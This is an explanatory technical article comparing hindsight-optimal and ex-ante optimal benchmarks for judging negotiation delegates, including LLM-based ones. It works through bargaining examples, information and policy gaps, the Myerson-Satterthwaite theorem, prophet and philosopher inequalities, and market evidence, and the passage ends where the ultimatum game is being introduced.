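# Hindsight-optimal and ex-ante optimal benchmarks for negotiation delegates

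## What are the two benchmarks, and how do they differ?

A negotiation delegate is a person or program that bargains on someone else's behalf, such as a lawyer, an estate agent, a purchasing manager or software built on a large language model. If a delegate pays 80 for something its client values at 100, the client gains 20. Whether that is a good result depends on what else was possible. The hindsight-optimal benchmark is the gain the client would have made at the lowest price the seller would have accepted. The ex-ante optimal benchmark is the gain the best negotiator could have expected to achieve without knowing that price.

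The delegate bargains on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal, with another party, called the counterpart. Each side has a reservation price, which is the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest price a seller would take. When the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, both sides would accept any price between the two. These prices form the bargaining range, also called the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). If a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would take as little as 40, the bargaining range is 40 to 100, and the price they agree on determines how they share the gain of 60.

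Negotiators usually keep their reservation prices to themselves. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard economic model of this situation to study language models that bargain with each other. The buyer has a private value for the item, the seller has a private cost, and each has a belief about the other's number. If they trade, the buyer gains its value minus the price and the seller gains the price minus its cost. If they don't, both gain nothing. Economists call a party's private information its type. A negotiator's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the counterpart's possible types before the negotiation starts, which might come from past sales, market data or a guess.

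A policy is a rule that specifies what the delegate does in each situation it can distinguish from others. One example is "Offer 40, and walk away if the seller refuses." If the delegate cannot see costs, "Offer 40 to sellers whose cost is 40, and 80 to sellers whose cost is 80" does not count as a policy, because the delegate cannot tell the two kinds of seller apart.

The hindsight-optimal deal is the best deal for the principal that the counterpart, given its private information, would have accepted. The ex-ante optimal policy (ex ante is Latin for "beforehand") is the policy with the highest expected value for the principal, averaged over the prior, among those that use only the delegate's information. The hindsight-optimal deal is different for each type of counterpart, while a single ex-ante optimal policy applies to all of them. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge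 and Jennings, 2006) points to the reason the benchmarks differ, which is that a buyer who knows the seller's reservation price would use a different strategy from a buyer who does not.

### A seller whose cost is 40 or 80

Suppose the principal values an item at 100. The seller's cost, which is also its reservation price, is 40 or 80 with equal probability. The delegate knows these odds but not the cost, and it can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller accepts any offer that covers its cost, and the principal gains nothing if there is no deal.

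Someone who knew the cost would offer exactly that amount. The principal would gain 60 from the low-cost seller and 20 from the high-cost seller, or 40 on average.

The delegate must choose one price for both sellers, and only 40 and 80 are worth considering. Both sellers refuse anything below 40. A price between 40 and 80 attracts only the low-cost seller, who would have accepted 40, and a price above 80 pays more than either seller requires. Offering 40 has an even chance of gaining 60 or nothing, for an expected gain of 30. Offering 80 guarantees a gain of 20. The ex-ante optimal offer is therefore 40. Fatima and colleagues apply the same logic to negotiations with several issues and a deadline. Their negotiator prepares one candidate offer for each type the opponent might be, then makes the offer with the highest expected utility.

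The table below sets these results side by side, and adds a delegate that offers 60, the average of the two possible costs.

| Offer | Gain if cost is 40 | Gain if cost is 80 | Average gain | Average shortfall from hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's exact cost (hindsight) | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 40 (ex-ante optimal) | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

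The delegate that offers 80 falls short of the hindsight-optimal benchmark by 20 on average, and this shortfall has two parts. The information gap is the average value of the hindsight-optimal deal minus the expected value of the ex-ante optimal policy, which is 40 − 30 = 10. No delegate with the same information and also limited to one offer could expect to close this gap. The policy gap is the expected value of the ex-ante optimal policy minus that of the delegate's own policy, which is 30 − 20 = 10. The delegate could have closed this gap by offering 40.

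The ex-ante optimal policy can look worse in a single negotiation. Regret here is the value of the hindsight-optimal deal minus the value obtained, though other literatures use other comparisons. Against the high-cost seller, the delegate that offers 80 gets the item, gains 20 and has no regret. The ex-ante optimal delegate offers 40, the seller refuses, and the principal loses a deal worth 20. An auditor who learned the seller's cost and saw only this negotiation would prefer the worse policy. Against the low-cost seller, offering 80 has a regret of 40 and offering 40 has none.

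Over many negotiations at these odds, average regret ranks the two delegates correctly, at 10 for the offer of 40 and 20 for the offer of 80. The ranking must be correct because average regret subtracts each delegate's average gain from the same figure, 40. A small or unrepresentative sample can still reverse the ranking.

Averaging percentages can reverse the ranking of the two delegates. Suppose an evaluator divides each gain by the hindsight-optimal value for that negotiation and averages the results. The delegate that offers 80 scores one third against the low-cost seller and 100% against the high-cost seller, an average of 67%. The delegate that offers 40 scores 100% and zero, an average of 50%. More data will not fix this, because the calculation gives a lost deal worth 20 the same weight as a captured deal worth 60. Dividing total gains by total hindsight value avoids the problem and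 gives 50% for the offer of 80 and 75% for the offer of 40. Deng and colleagues divide totals this way to measure efficiency, although they count the joint gains of buyer and seller, not the gains of one principal.

The ex-ante benchmark also has a weakness, because it depends on the prior. If the chance of a low-cost seller is *q*, offering 40 is worth 60*q* and offering 80 is worth 20, so the best offer changes when *q* passes one third. *Possibly-Final Offers* (Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser, 2006) derives the corresponding rule for a seller who faces a buyer with either a high or a low reservation price. The seller should charge the high price only if the chance of a high-value buyer exceeds the ratio of the low price to the high one. Two evaluators who disagree about the odds can therefore disagree about which policy was best, even if they agree on every fact about the negotiation. Finding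 the hindsight-optimal deal in a single negotiation requires only the counterpart's reservation price, not a prior. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a similar contrast between methods that need a known prior and methods judged against the best policy in hindsight.

The delegate cannot close the information gap just by asking the seller for its cost. If the delegate promised to pay whatever cost the seller reported, the low-cost seller would report 80 and keep the extra 40. Miller and colleagues note the same obstacle in their model, where a seller who could see each buyer's type would charge each one its full reservation price. A seller who cannot see types cannot do this, because high-value buyers would behave like low-value ones.

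Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives a numerical example of this temptation. The seller values an object at 0 or 80 and the buyer values it at 100 or 20, with all of these equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and proposes the midpoint between the two reports whenever the buyer's is higher. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at 0 expects to gain 30 by telling the truth and 45 by claiming to value it at 80.

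### Ex ante, interim and ex post

The term "ex ante" belongs to a set of three that economists use for the stages at which information becomes available. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency. These differ in the stage at which one evaluates people's welfare, and in whether one takes into account that people need a reason to reveal what they know. The lecture notes in Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025) define the stages as follows:

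- Ex ante: no party knows any type, including its own. Expected value is an average over everyone's types.
- Interim: each party knows its own type but not the others'. Expected value is an average over the other parties' types, given one's own.
- Ex post: every party's type is known, and there are no types left to average over.

Which arrangement looks best can depend on the stage at which it is judged. Myerson compares several plans for the mediator, all of which give both traders a reason to be honest. Under the first plan, a seller with a value of 0 expects to gain 33.33 and a seller with a value of 80 expects nothing, for an ex-ante average of 16.67. No other such plan gives both traders more ex ante. Under the second plan, the two types of seller expect 28.13 and 3.13, for an average of 15.63. A seller would choose the first plan before learning the object's value, but the second after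 learning that the value was 80.

Even the plan that averages 16.67 misses a mutually beneficial trade in one negotiation out of twelve. In hindsight, the traders clearly lost something in those cases, but Myerson shows that no plan compatible with honesty misses such trades less often. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives the equivalent result for take-it-or-leave-it offers. A seller who does not know the buyer's value will ask for more than the object is worth to the seller, and will sometimes lose a buyer who would have paid an acceptable price. The same thing happens with the roles reversed in the running example, when the seller refuses the buyer's offer of 40.

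The name "ex-ante optimal" is slightly loose, because "ex ante" here means before the counterpart's type is revealed. Strictly speaking, a delegate that knows its principal's wishes but not the counterpart's is at the interim stage. The delegate in the example, for instance, knows that the item is worth 100 to the principal and is uncertain only about the seller.

The loose usage does not change which policy is best. Brown University's notes prove that ex-ante and interim equilibria coincide, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party can gain by deviating alone. The same reasoning applies to a single delegate. Before the delegate learns what the item is worth to the principal, a plan's expected value is a sum with one term for each value the principal might have, weighted by its probability. The delegate can choose its action separately for each value, so if the counterpart's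 behaviour stays the same, the best overall plan includes the best action for every value with positive probability. Myerson's plans, however, involve a trade-off between types because the mediator must set one consistent scheme for all of them, and a better price for one type gives the other a stronger reason to imitate it.

The hindsight-optimal deal also differs from an ex-post evaluation of a policy. Evaluated ex post, the policy of offering 40 is worth 60 against one seller and nothing against the other, but the offer is 40 in both cases. The hindsight benchmark sets the offer using the seller's cost, so the offer becomes 80 when the cost is 80. The delegate did not have that information when it had to choose.

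### The general formulas

Let θ be the counterpart's type and let E denote the average over the prior. Let *h*(θ) be the value to the principal of the hindsight-optimal deal with type θ, or zero if no deal is worth making. Let *u*(π, θ) be the expected value to the principal of using policy π against that type. Three averages follow:

- average hindsight value: *H* = E[*h*(θ)]
- expected value of the delegate's policy: *V*(π) = E[*u*(π, θ)]
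- expected value of the ex-ante optimal policy: *V*\* = the largest *V*(π) among the policies open to the delegate

The information gap is *H* − *V*\*, and the policy gap is *V*\* − *V*(π). Together they make up the whole shortfall from hindsight:

*H* − *V*(π) = (*H* − *V*\*) + (*V*\* − *V*(π))

For the delegate that offers 80, this is 40 − 20 = (40 − 30) + (30 − 20).

The policy gap cannot be negative, because *V*\* is by definition the largest value available. The proof that the information gap cannot be negative takes two lines:

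1. For every policy π and type θ, *u*(π, θ) ≤ *h*(θ), because any deal the policy reaches is one that type θ accepted, and *h*(θ) is at least as large as the value of any such deal or of no deal.
2. Averaging both sides over the prior gives *V*(π) ≤ *H* for every policy, including the best one, so *V*\* ≤ *H*.

The two benchmarks are equal only when a single policy does as well as the hindsight-optimal policy against every type with positive probability. This happens, for instance, when the delegate already knows the seller's cost.

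The closest published version of this split comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act through trial and error. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) consider a program in an unknown environment, which corresponds to the unknown counterpart here. They show that the program's expected shortfall from an oracle that knows the environment is the sum of two terms. The first is the shortfall of the best policy for the prior, which corresponds to the information gap, and the second is the program's own shortfall from that policy, which corresponds to the policy gap.

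Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, call the information gap the "minimum Bayesian regret". They interpret it as the inherent difficulty of a problem that comes from not knowing the environment, and note that it does not depend on the algorithm. Two negotiation delegates with the same information, prior and permitted policies therefore face the same information gap, however differently they bargain.

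Kleine Buening and colleagues also present the split as a graph, which can be redrawn for the 40-or-80 seller. The horizontal axis is the chance *q* that the seller's cost is low, and the vertical axis is the principal's expected gain. Offering 40 gives a straight line that rises from 0 to 60, and offering 80 gives a flat line at 20. The ex-ante optimal value follows whichever line is higher, so it is flat until *q* reaches one third and rises after that. The average hindsight value is a straight line from 20 to 60. The information gap is the vertical distance between the hindsight line and the ex-ante optimal one. It is zero at both ends, where the delegate is certain of the cost, and reaches its maximum of about 13.3 at one third, where the two offers are equally good. At even odds it is 10. The policy gap is the vertical distance from the ex-ante optimal line down to the line for the delegate's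 own offer.

Stochastic programming, a branch of mathematics for planning under uncertainty, has older names for similar quantities. *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) reproduces the standard definitions and credits the basic result to Birge and Louveaux. The information gap in the seller example is the "expected value of perfect information", which is the average value of the best decision for each scenario minus the value of the best single decision made in advance.

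The "value of the stochastic solution" is the policy gap of a planner who treats the uncertain quantity as if it were certain to equal its average. In the seller example, this planner assumes a cost of 60 and offers 60. Only the low-cost seller accepts, so the expected gain is 20 and the policy gap is 10. The offer of 80 has the same policy gap, but a principal might choose it because it guarantees a purchase. A principal has no such reason to offer 60, which does worse than 40 against the low-cost seller and no better against the high-cost one.

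In real planning problems, the shortfall from hindsight can divide very differently than in this example. *Securing the Flow* (2026) reports both parts for a model of energy shipping in which key sea passages may close. The best plan made in advance had an expected cost of about 58,402 in the model's units. Perfect information would have reduced this by only 15.92, or 0.03%, whereas planning for the average scenario increased it by 787.37, or 1.35%. The policy gap therefore made up about 98% of the average-scenario plan's shortfall, compared with half for the delegate that offers 60.

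## How much of the hindsight-optimal value can the best policy obtain?

The ex-ante optimal policy obtains 75% of the hindsight-optimal value against the seller whose cost is 40 or 80. This share depends on how much the delegate doesn't know and what the rules let it do about that. The share is close to 100% in some negotiations and can be close to zero in others.

### One offer to a seller with any cost between 0 and 1

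Suppose the principal values an item at 1, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The delegate again makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller accepts an offer of *p* if its cost is *p* or less, which has probability *p*, and the principal then gains 1 − *p*. The expected gain is therefore *p*(1 − *p*). Its derivative, 1 − 2*p*, is zero at *p* = 1/2, so the best offer is 1/2, with an expected gain of 1/4.

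Someone who knew the cost *c* would offer *c* and gain 1 − *c*, which averages 1/2. The best policy therefore obtains half of the hindsight-optimal value, and the information gap is 1/4.

Lost deals and overpayment contribute equally to this gap. Half of the time, the seller's cost is above 1/2 and the seller refuses, so the principal loses a deal worth 1/4 on average. The other half of the time, the seller accepts but would have taken 1/4 less on average. With a higher offer, the principal would lose fewer deals but overpay by more. If the principal offered 1, the seller would always accept, but the principal would gain nothing.

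The best policy sometimes obtains less than half of the hindsight-optimal value. Suppose the principal values an item at 64, and the seller's cost is 63 with probability 1/2, 62 with probability 1/4, 60 with probability 1/8, 56 with probability 1/16, 48 with probability 1/32, and 32 or 0 with probability 1/64 each. The principal only needs to consider offers equal to one of these costs.

| Offer | Chance that the seller accepts | Gain if the seller accepts | Expected gain |
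|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 62 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 60 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 56 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| 48 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 |
| 32 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/64 | 64 | 1 |

Each of these offers has an expected gain of 1, so no policy can do better than 1. The average hindsight value is 4, because each of the six highest costs contributes 1/2 and the cost of 0 contributes 1. The best policy therefore obtains 25% of the hindsight value. If the item's value doubles to 128 and the list of costs continues in the same pattern, the hindsight value rises to 4.5 and the best policy still earns 1. Further doublings push the share towards zero, even though the delegate knows the odds exactly.

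### When both sides have private values

In most negotiations the counterpart is also unsure about the principal. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a simple game of this kind in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Each side knows only its own number. The game then has an equilibrium in which both sides follow linear rules:

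- the buyer bids (2/3)*v* + 1/12
- the seller asks (2/3)*c* + 1/4

The buyer's rule follows from a trade-off similar to the one in the single-offer case. Under the seller's rule, asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer that raises its bid slightly above *b* closes a few more deals, each worth *v* − *b*. It also pays half of the increase on every deal it would have closed anyway, which are those with asks between 1/4 and *b*. The two effects balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, and solving for *b* gives the buyer's rule. The seller's rule follows in the same way.

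Under these two rules, the bid reaches the ask only when *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.8 and a seller with a cost of 0.5 trade at 0.6. If the buyer's value is 0.7 instead, the bid is 0.55 and the ask is about 0.58, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.5 and 0.7 would have benefited both.

Let *d* be the difference *v* − *c*. For positive *d* its density is 1 − *d*, so trading whenever the buyer values the item more would produce average joint gains of

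∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6.

In the equilibrium, the integral starts at 1/4 instead of 0, which gives 9/64, or 84% of the maximum. The traders miss 44% of the mutually beneficial deals but only 16% of the value, because the deals they miss are the ones with the smallest gains.

These are joint gains, and a delegate's principal receives only part of them. The next table shows each side's gains separately and adds the case in which the buyer makes one final offer. As in the single-offer problem, the buyer does best by offering half of its value.

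| How they trade | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays exactly the seller's cost (hindsight) | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Buyer makes one final offer | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Sealed offers | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |

With sealed offers, a delegate that follows the buyer's equilibrium rule obtains 42% of its principal's hindsight-optimal value. Its policy gap is zero because no other bid does better against this seller. Most of the 0.096 shortfall is money the seller keeps, and only 0.026 is value that neither side receives. The right to make a final offer raises the buyer's share to 50% but lowers the joint gain because more deals fail.

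### Why some loss is unavoidable

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that changing the rules cannot remove the joint loss. The theorem assumes that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and that each can fall anywhere in its own interval, with the two intervals overlapping. It also assumes that both sides can walk away and that no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

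The proof begins with a simplification called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could privately ask both sides for their numbers, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because a lie would make the mediator play the wrong strategy for the liar. It is therefore enough to show that no mediator can give both sides a reason to be honest and still complete every worthwhile trade.

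With values between 0 and 1, the argument is short:

1. If every worthwhile trade goes through, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*.
2. A buyer with a slightly higher value, *v* + *δ*, could claim to have value *v*. It would get the same deals at the same prices, and each would be worth *δ* more to it. To keep this buyer honest, the mediator must let it gain at least *vδ* more than the buyer with value *v*.
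3. Adding up these increments from 0 to *v* gives a gain of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 across buyers.
4. The same reasoning for sellers also gives an average of at least 1/6.
5. Honesty therefore costs at least 1/3 on average, but trade creates only 1/6.

An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6, which is the minimum subsidy Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate. They also show that the linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game has the highest joint gains of any equilibrium of any bargaining game in this setting. The maximum joint gain without a subsidy is therefore 9/64.

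The theorem requires a continuous range of possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, all equally likely. At a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile trade happens. The theorem also assumes that the item's monetary value to each person doesn't depend on their wealth. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and study goods that people want more of as they become richer. They find that efficient trade is possible if people's preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

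The theorem also does not imply that the loss is large. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss is at most half of the full-information gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

Actual losses can exceed the unavoidable minimum because a game can have bad equilibria. In the sealed-offer game, suppose every seller asks 1 and every buyer bids 0. Nobody trades, but neither side can gain by changing its price alone, so this is an equilibrium. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria whose efficiency ranges from the best possible down to zero. In the eight laboratory experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, however, people captured a large part of the available gains, and their bids roughly resembled the linear rules.

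The value of the ex-ante optimal policy therefore depends on the counterpart's behavior as well as its reservation price. Against a seller who always asks 1, the best policy earns nothing, even if the seller's cost is 0.

### Losses in real markets

Real values need not follow the uniform distribution in the example. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, estimated the losses in the American wholesale used-car market from about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The seller sets a secret reserve price and car dealers bid. If the highest bid is below the reserve, that bidder can bargain with the seller, usually by phone, with the bid as the first offer.

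Larsen inferred the distribution of buyers' values for the cars from the auction prices, and used sellers' responses to the first offer to put upper and lower bounds on the distribution of their values. A seller who accepts the offer must value the car at no more than that price, and one who walks away must value it at no less. Because sellers' values are only bounded, his results are ranges.

When the seller was a car dealer, trading whenever the buyer valued the car more than the seller did would have produced average joint gains of $2,442 to $5,045 per negotiation. Actual bargaining lost 17–23% of those gains. About 35% of negotiations failed, and in roughly half of those the buyer valued the car more. When the seller was a large institution, such as a bank or rental company, the loss was 12–20%.

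The obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified explains little of this. Larsen estimates that the best possible procedure would have fallen only $9 to $59 short of the full-information gains, because most buyers valued the car more than the seller did and the trades it would miss were worth little. He suggests other explanations, including inefficient equilibria and the offer-and-counteroffer format. He also estimates that bargaining with a randomly chosen bidder instead of the highest bidder would lose 39–45% of the joint gains.

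Private information can cost one side much more than it must cost the two sides together. Larsen estimates that a buyer who could make one final offer would gain $1,416 to $3,962 on average. The hindsight-optimal deal would give the buyer the whole joint gain, so the best final offer obtains 58% of the hindsight value at the low end of the estimates and 79% at the high end. The buyer loses roughly $1,000 to private information in either case, while the unavoidable loss to the two sides together is less than $60.

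Actual buyers gained only $822 to $845. The difference from the final-offer figure is not purely a policy gap, because these buyers had fewer options. The auction price set a floor under their offers, and the seller could always reply with a counteroffer.

Bargaining on eBay also often fails when a deal would be worthwhile. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen (2024) estimated bounds on buyers' and sellers' values from sequences of offers. Their weakest assumption was that people accept and reject offers rationally. A stronger one was that people who value an item more never make lower offers than people who value it less. For the median product, 37% of negotiations ended without a deal even when the buyer valued the item more than the seller did.

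Some economists already measure negotiators against an ex-ante benchmark. *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* (Larsen and Zhang, 2021) defines bargaining power as a party's payoff divided by what it would expect to get from making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the used-car market, the paper finds that buyers and sellers have similar power on average, but manufacturers have much more than other sellers. The buyer in the sealed-offer game scores 84% by this measure, compared with 42% when measured against the hindsight-optimal value.

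### Offers that arrive one at a time

Some delegates choose among offers instead of making them. An estate agent, for example, may have to accept or refuse each buyer's offer before the next one arrives. Suppose that refused buyers don't return, that the offers are independent, and that the agent knows the probability distribution of each offer in advance but learns its amount only when the buyer makes it. The hindsight-optimal deal is then the highest offer. Computer scientists describe it as the choice of a prophet who foresees every offer, and they call a guaranteed share of the prophet's value a prophet inequality.

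The best possible guarantee is one half. To see why no policy can promise more, suppose the first offer is certain to be worth 1. The second is worth 1/*ε* with a small probability *ε*, and nothing otherwise. Accepting the first offer gains 1. Refusing it and waiting gains *ε* × 1/*ε*, which is also 1 on average. The prophet takes the second offer when it is valuable and the first offer otherwise, for an average of

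*ε* × 1/*ε* + (1 − *ε*) × 1 = 2 − *ε*.

The best policy therefore obtains a share of 1/(2 − *ε*), which approaches one half as *ε* shrinks. If the second offer has a 1% chance of being worth 100, the share is 1/1.99, or about 50.3%. *Combinatorial Philosopher Inequalities* (Sun, Tang and Wang, 2025) describes this as the classic hard case.

A delegate can always secure half of the hindsight-optimal value on average. Krengel and Sucheston proved this in the 1970s, and Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a single fixed threshold is enough (Huang, Tang and Wajc, 2024, *Online Matching*). In one proof, the threshold *T* is half of the prophet's average value, and the delegate accepts the first offer of at least *T*. Let *p* be the probability that at least one offer reaches *T*.

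1. With probability *p* the delegate accepts an offer and gains at least *T*. This contributes *pT* to its expected gain.
2. An accepted offer may also exceed *T*. The delegate reaches each buyer without having accepted an earlier offer with probability at least 1 − *p*, whatever that buyer will offer. The expected excess is therefore at least 1 − *p* times the sum of every offer's expected excess over *T*.
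3. That sum is at least as large as the expected excess of the highest offer. The highest offer averages 2*T*, so its expected excess is at least *T*, and step 2 contributes at least (1 − *p*)*T*.
4. The total is at least *pT* + (1 − *p*)*T* = *T*, which is half of the prophet's average.

A delegate that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer has no such minimum, as the example of the item worth 64 showed. That delegate must name its price before it learns anything about the seller, whereas the estate agent sees each offer before deciding and is uncertain only about later ones.

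The guarantee can also change with the principal's goal. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) studies a decision-maker who divides a fixed budget among *n* recipients as they arrive. Half is still achievable if fairness depends on what each recipient receives on average, but the guarantee falls to 1/*n* if every outcome must be fair and the measure gives heavy weight to the worst-off.

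One half is a worst case, and ordinary cases are often much better. Suppose three buyers will each offer an amount that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues give the standard method for finding the best policy, which works backwards from the last buyer:

- The delegate should accept any offer from the third buyer, which is worth 1/2 on average.
- It should therefore accept the second buyer's offer only if it is at least 1/2. Facing the last two buyers with this rule is worth 5/8.
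- It should accept the first buyer's offer only if it is at least 5/8. The whole policy is worth 89/128, or about 0.695.

The highest of the three offers averages 0.75, so the best policy obtains about 93% of the hindsight-optimal value.

### From prophets to philosophers

A low score against the prophet can be due entirely to the information gap. In the example with a sure offer of 1, accepting it and waiting for the second offer both score about 50%, and no other policy scores higher.

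*Prophet Secretary Against the Online Optimal* (Dütting, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares an algorithm with the ex-ante optimal policy instead. The paper assumes that policy has unlimited computing power, so an algorithm falls short of it only because the algorithm's own computation is limited. *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* (Braverman, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2024) calls this policy a philosopher because it cannot see the future but has unlimited time to think. A philosopher inequality guarantees that an algorithm can achieve a certain share of the philosopher's value in a reasonable amount of time.

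The philosopher's policy is easy to find when a delegate sells one item to buyers who arrive in a known order, but much harder to find when there are several different items. Whether to sell a table to the current buyer may depend on which chairs are left, so the delegate needs a plan for every possible set of unsold items, and with thirty items there are more than a billion such sets.

Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that when each buyer wants one item, even approximating the best policy beyond a certain accuracy is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as difficult as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast algorithm exists for PSPACE-hard problems. Braverman and colleagues extended the result to the simpler case in which every possible sale is worth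 the same.

The hardness result rules out only near-perfect approximations. Huang and colleagues give the proven limit as 0.99999 of the best policy's value. Braverman and colleagues' algorithm guarantees 0.678 of that value, whereas the best possible guarantee against the prophet is 0.5. Nobody has shown where between 0.678 and 0.99999 the true limit lies.

Even when nobody can calculate a value, researchers can prove that an algorithm obtains at least a certain share of it by comparing the algorithm with an upper bound on that value. They get the bound from a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The program chooses the probability of each possible sale. Its key constraint is that the probability of selling an item to a given buyer is at most the probability that the buyer arrives, multiplied by the probability that the item is still unsold. This constraint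 holds because a delegate doesn't know in advance whether a particular buyer will arrive, so it cannot use that knowledge to decide whether to hold an item back.

In the example with two offers, let *x* be the probability of accepting the sure offer and *y* the probability of accepting the valuable one. The expected gain is *x* + *y*/*ε*. Without the foresight constraint, *y* can be as high as *ε* while *x* is 1 − *ε*, which gives the prophet's 2 − *ε*. With the constraint, *y* is at most *ε*(1 − *x*), so the expected gain is at most *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1, which is the value of the best policy.

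With several items, the program's value can exceed that of any real policy. It is still useful for evaluation because a delegate that earns 90% of the program's value earns at least 90% of the best policy's value.

Sun and colleagues extended this approach in 2025 to buyers who want bundles of items. Their algorithm guarantees a share above one half if each additional item is worth less to a buyer the more that buyer already has. They also found that for a broader class of preferences, called XOS, the linear program's value can be twice that of the best policy. Comparing an algorithm with this program therefore cannot prove a guarantee above one half for XOS buyers, although using a better upper bound might.

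The best policy can sometimes be approximated efficiently even when it must cover a very large number of situations. Dütting, Gergatsouli and colleagues consider a seller with one item whose buyers arrive in random order. Calculating the best policy exactly requires keeping track of which buyers have yet to arrive, so the calculation grows exponentially with the number of buyers. Their algorithm treats similar buyers as interchangeable and can come as close to the best policy as desired in polynomial time, meaning that for any chosen accuracy, the running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of buyers.

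### Learning from earlier offers

In real negotiations, early offers help predict later ones. A low first bid for a house may mean the market is weak. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) studies a delegate that knows several possible markets and their probabilities but not which market it is in. Offers arrive one at a time, and the delegate updates these probabilities after each one.

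One of their examples has three offers and two possible markets. In the common market, most offers are worthless and a few are decent. In the rare one, every offer is at least decent and a few are enormous. After a worthless first offer, the delegate knows it is in the common market and should take the next decent offer. After a decent first offer, the rare market is likely enough that the delegate should wait. The best policy earns about 5 in the example's units, while the best policy that ignores earlier offers earns about 4.

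AmaniHamedani and colleagues found that the two benchmarks behave very differently in this setting. Their algorithms can come as close to the best policy as desired, in polynomial time in some versions of the problem and only slightly longer in others. The share of the prophet's value that any policy can guarantee is much lower:

- If the offers in each market are independent and follow the same distribution, the guarantee falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of possible markets grows. (Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718.)
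- If different buyers' offers follow different distributions, the guarantee is at most 1 divided by the number of possible markets.
- If offers can depend on each other even within one market, the guarantee is 1 divided by the number of offers.

With 20 offers of the last kind, there are cases in which even the best policy obtains only about 5% of the hindsight-optimal value.

The algorithm starts from the prophet's value. After each offer, it forecasts the highest offer in the whole sequence from the offers so far. It then randomises between a simple rule that guarantees a share *α* of the prophet's value and a rule that accepts the first offer above some fraction of the forecast. This mixture guarantees 1/(1 + ln(1/*α*)) of the best policy's value, which is 50% when *α* is 37%. The algorithm then lowers its forecasts, which were too high because they were based on perfect foresight, and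 repeats the procedure. The guarantee rises to 59%, then 66%, and eventually as close to 100% as desired.

These calculations require a market model in which the algorithm can look up the probability of each possible next offer and the expected highest offer, given everything that has happened so far. AmaniHamedani and colleagues show that if the algorithm only has a simulator that generates random continuations, it cannot guarantee more than 6/7 of the best policy's value in polynomial time, even when there is only one possible market.

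## What does hindsight assume about the counterpart?

In the examples so far, a seller accepts any offer that covers its cost, whatever happened earlier in the negotiation. An evaluator who learns the cost can therefore work out the best deal in hindsight. Real counterparts also turn down offers they find unfair, react to the way the delegate opened, and behave differently from one day to the next. With such counterparts, "the best result in hindsight" can mean at least four things:

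- **The edge of the bargaining range** is a deal at the price where the counterpart only just breaks even, so that the principal takes the whole gain.
- **The best reply** is the policy with the highest expected value for someone who knows the counterpart's type and how that type responds to each offer.
- **The clairvoyant plan** is the best plan for someone who also knows how every chance event will turn out.
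- **The best fixed policy** is the single policy that would have earned the most over a whole series of negotiations.

### Refusing a profitable deal

Even a delegate that knows everything about the counterpart cannot always reach the edge of the bargaining range. The clearest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so the edge of the range is an offer of almost nothing.

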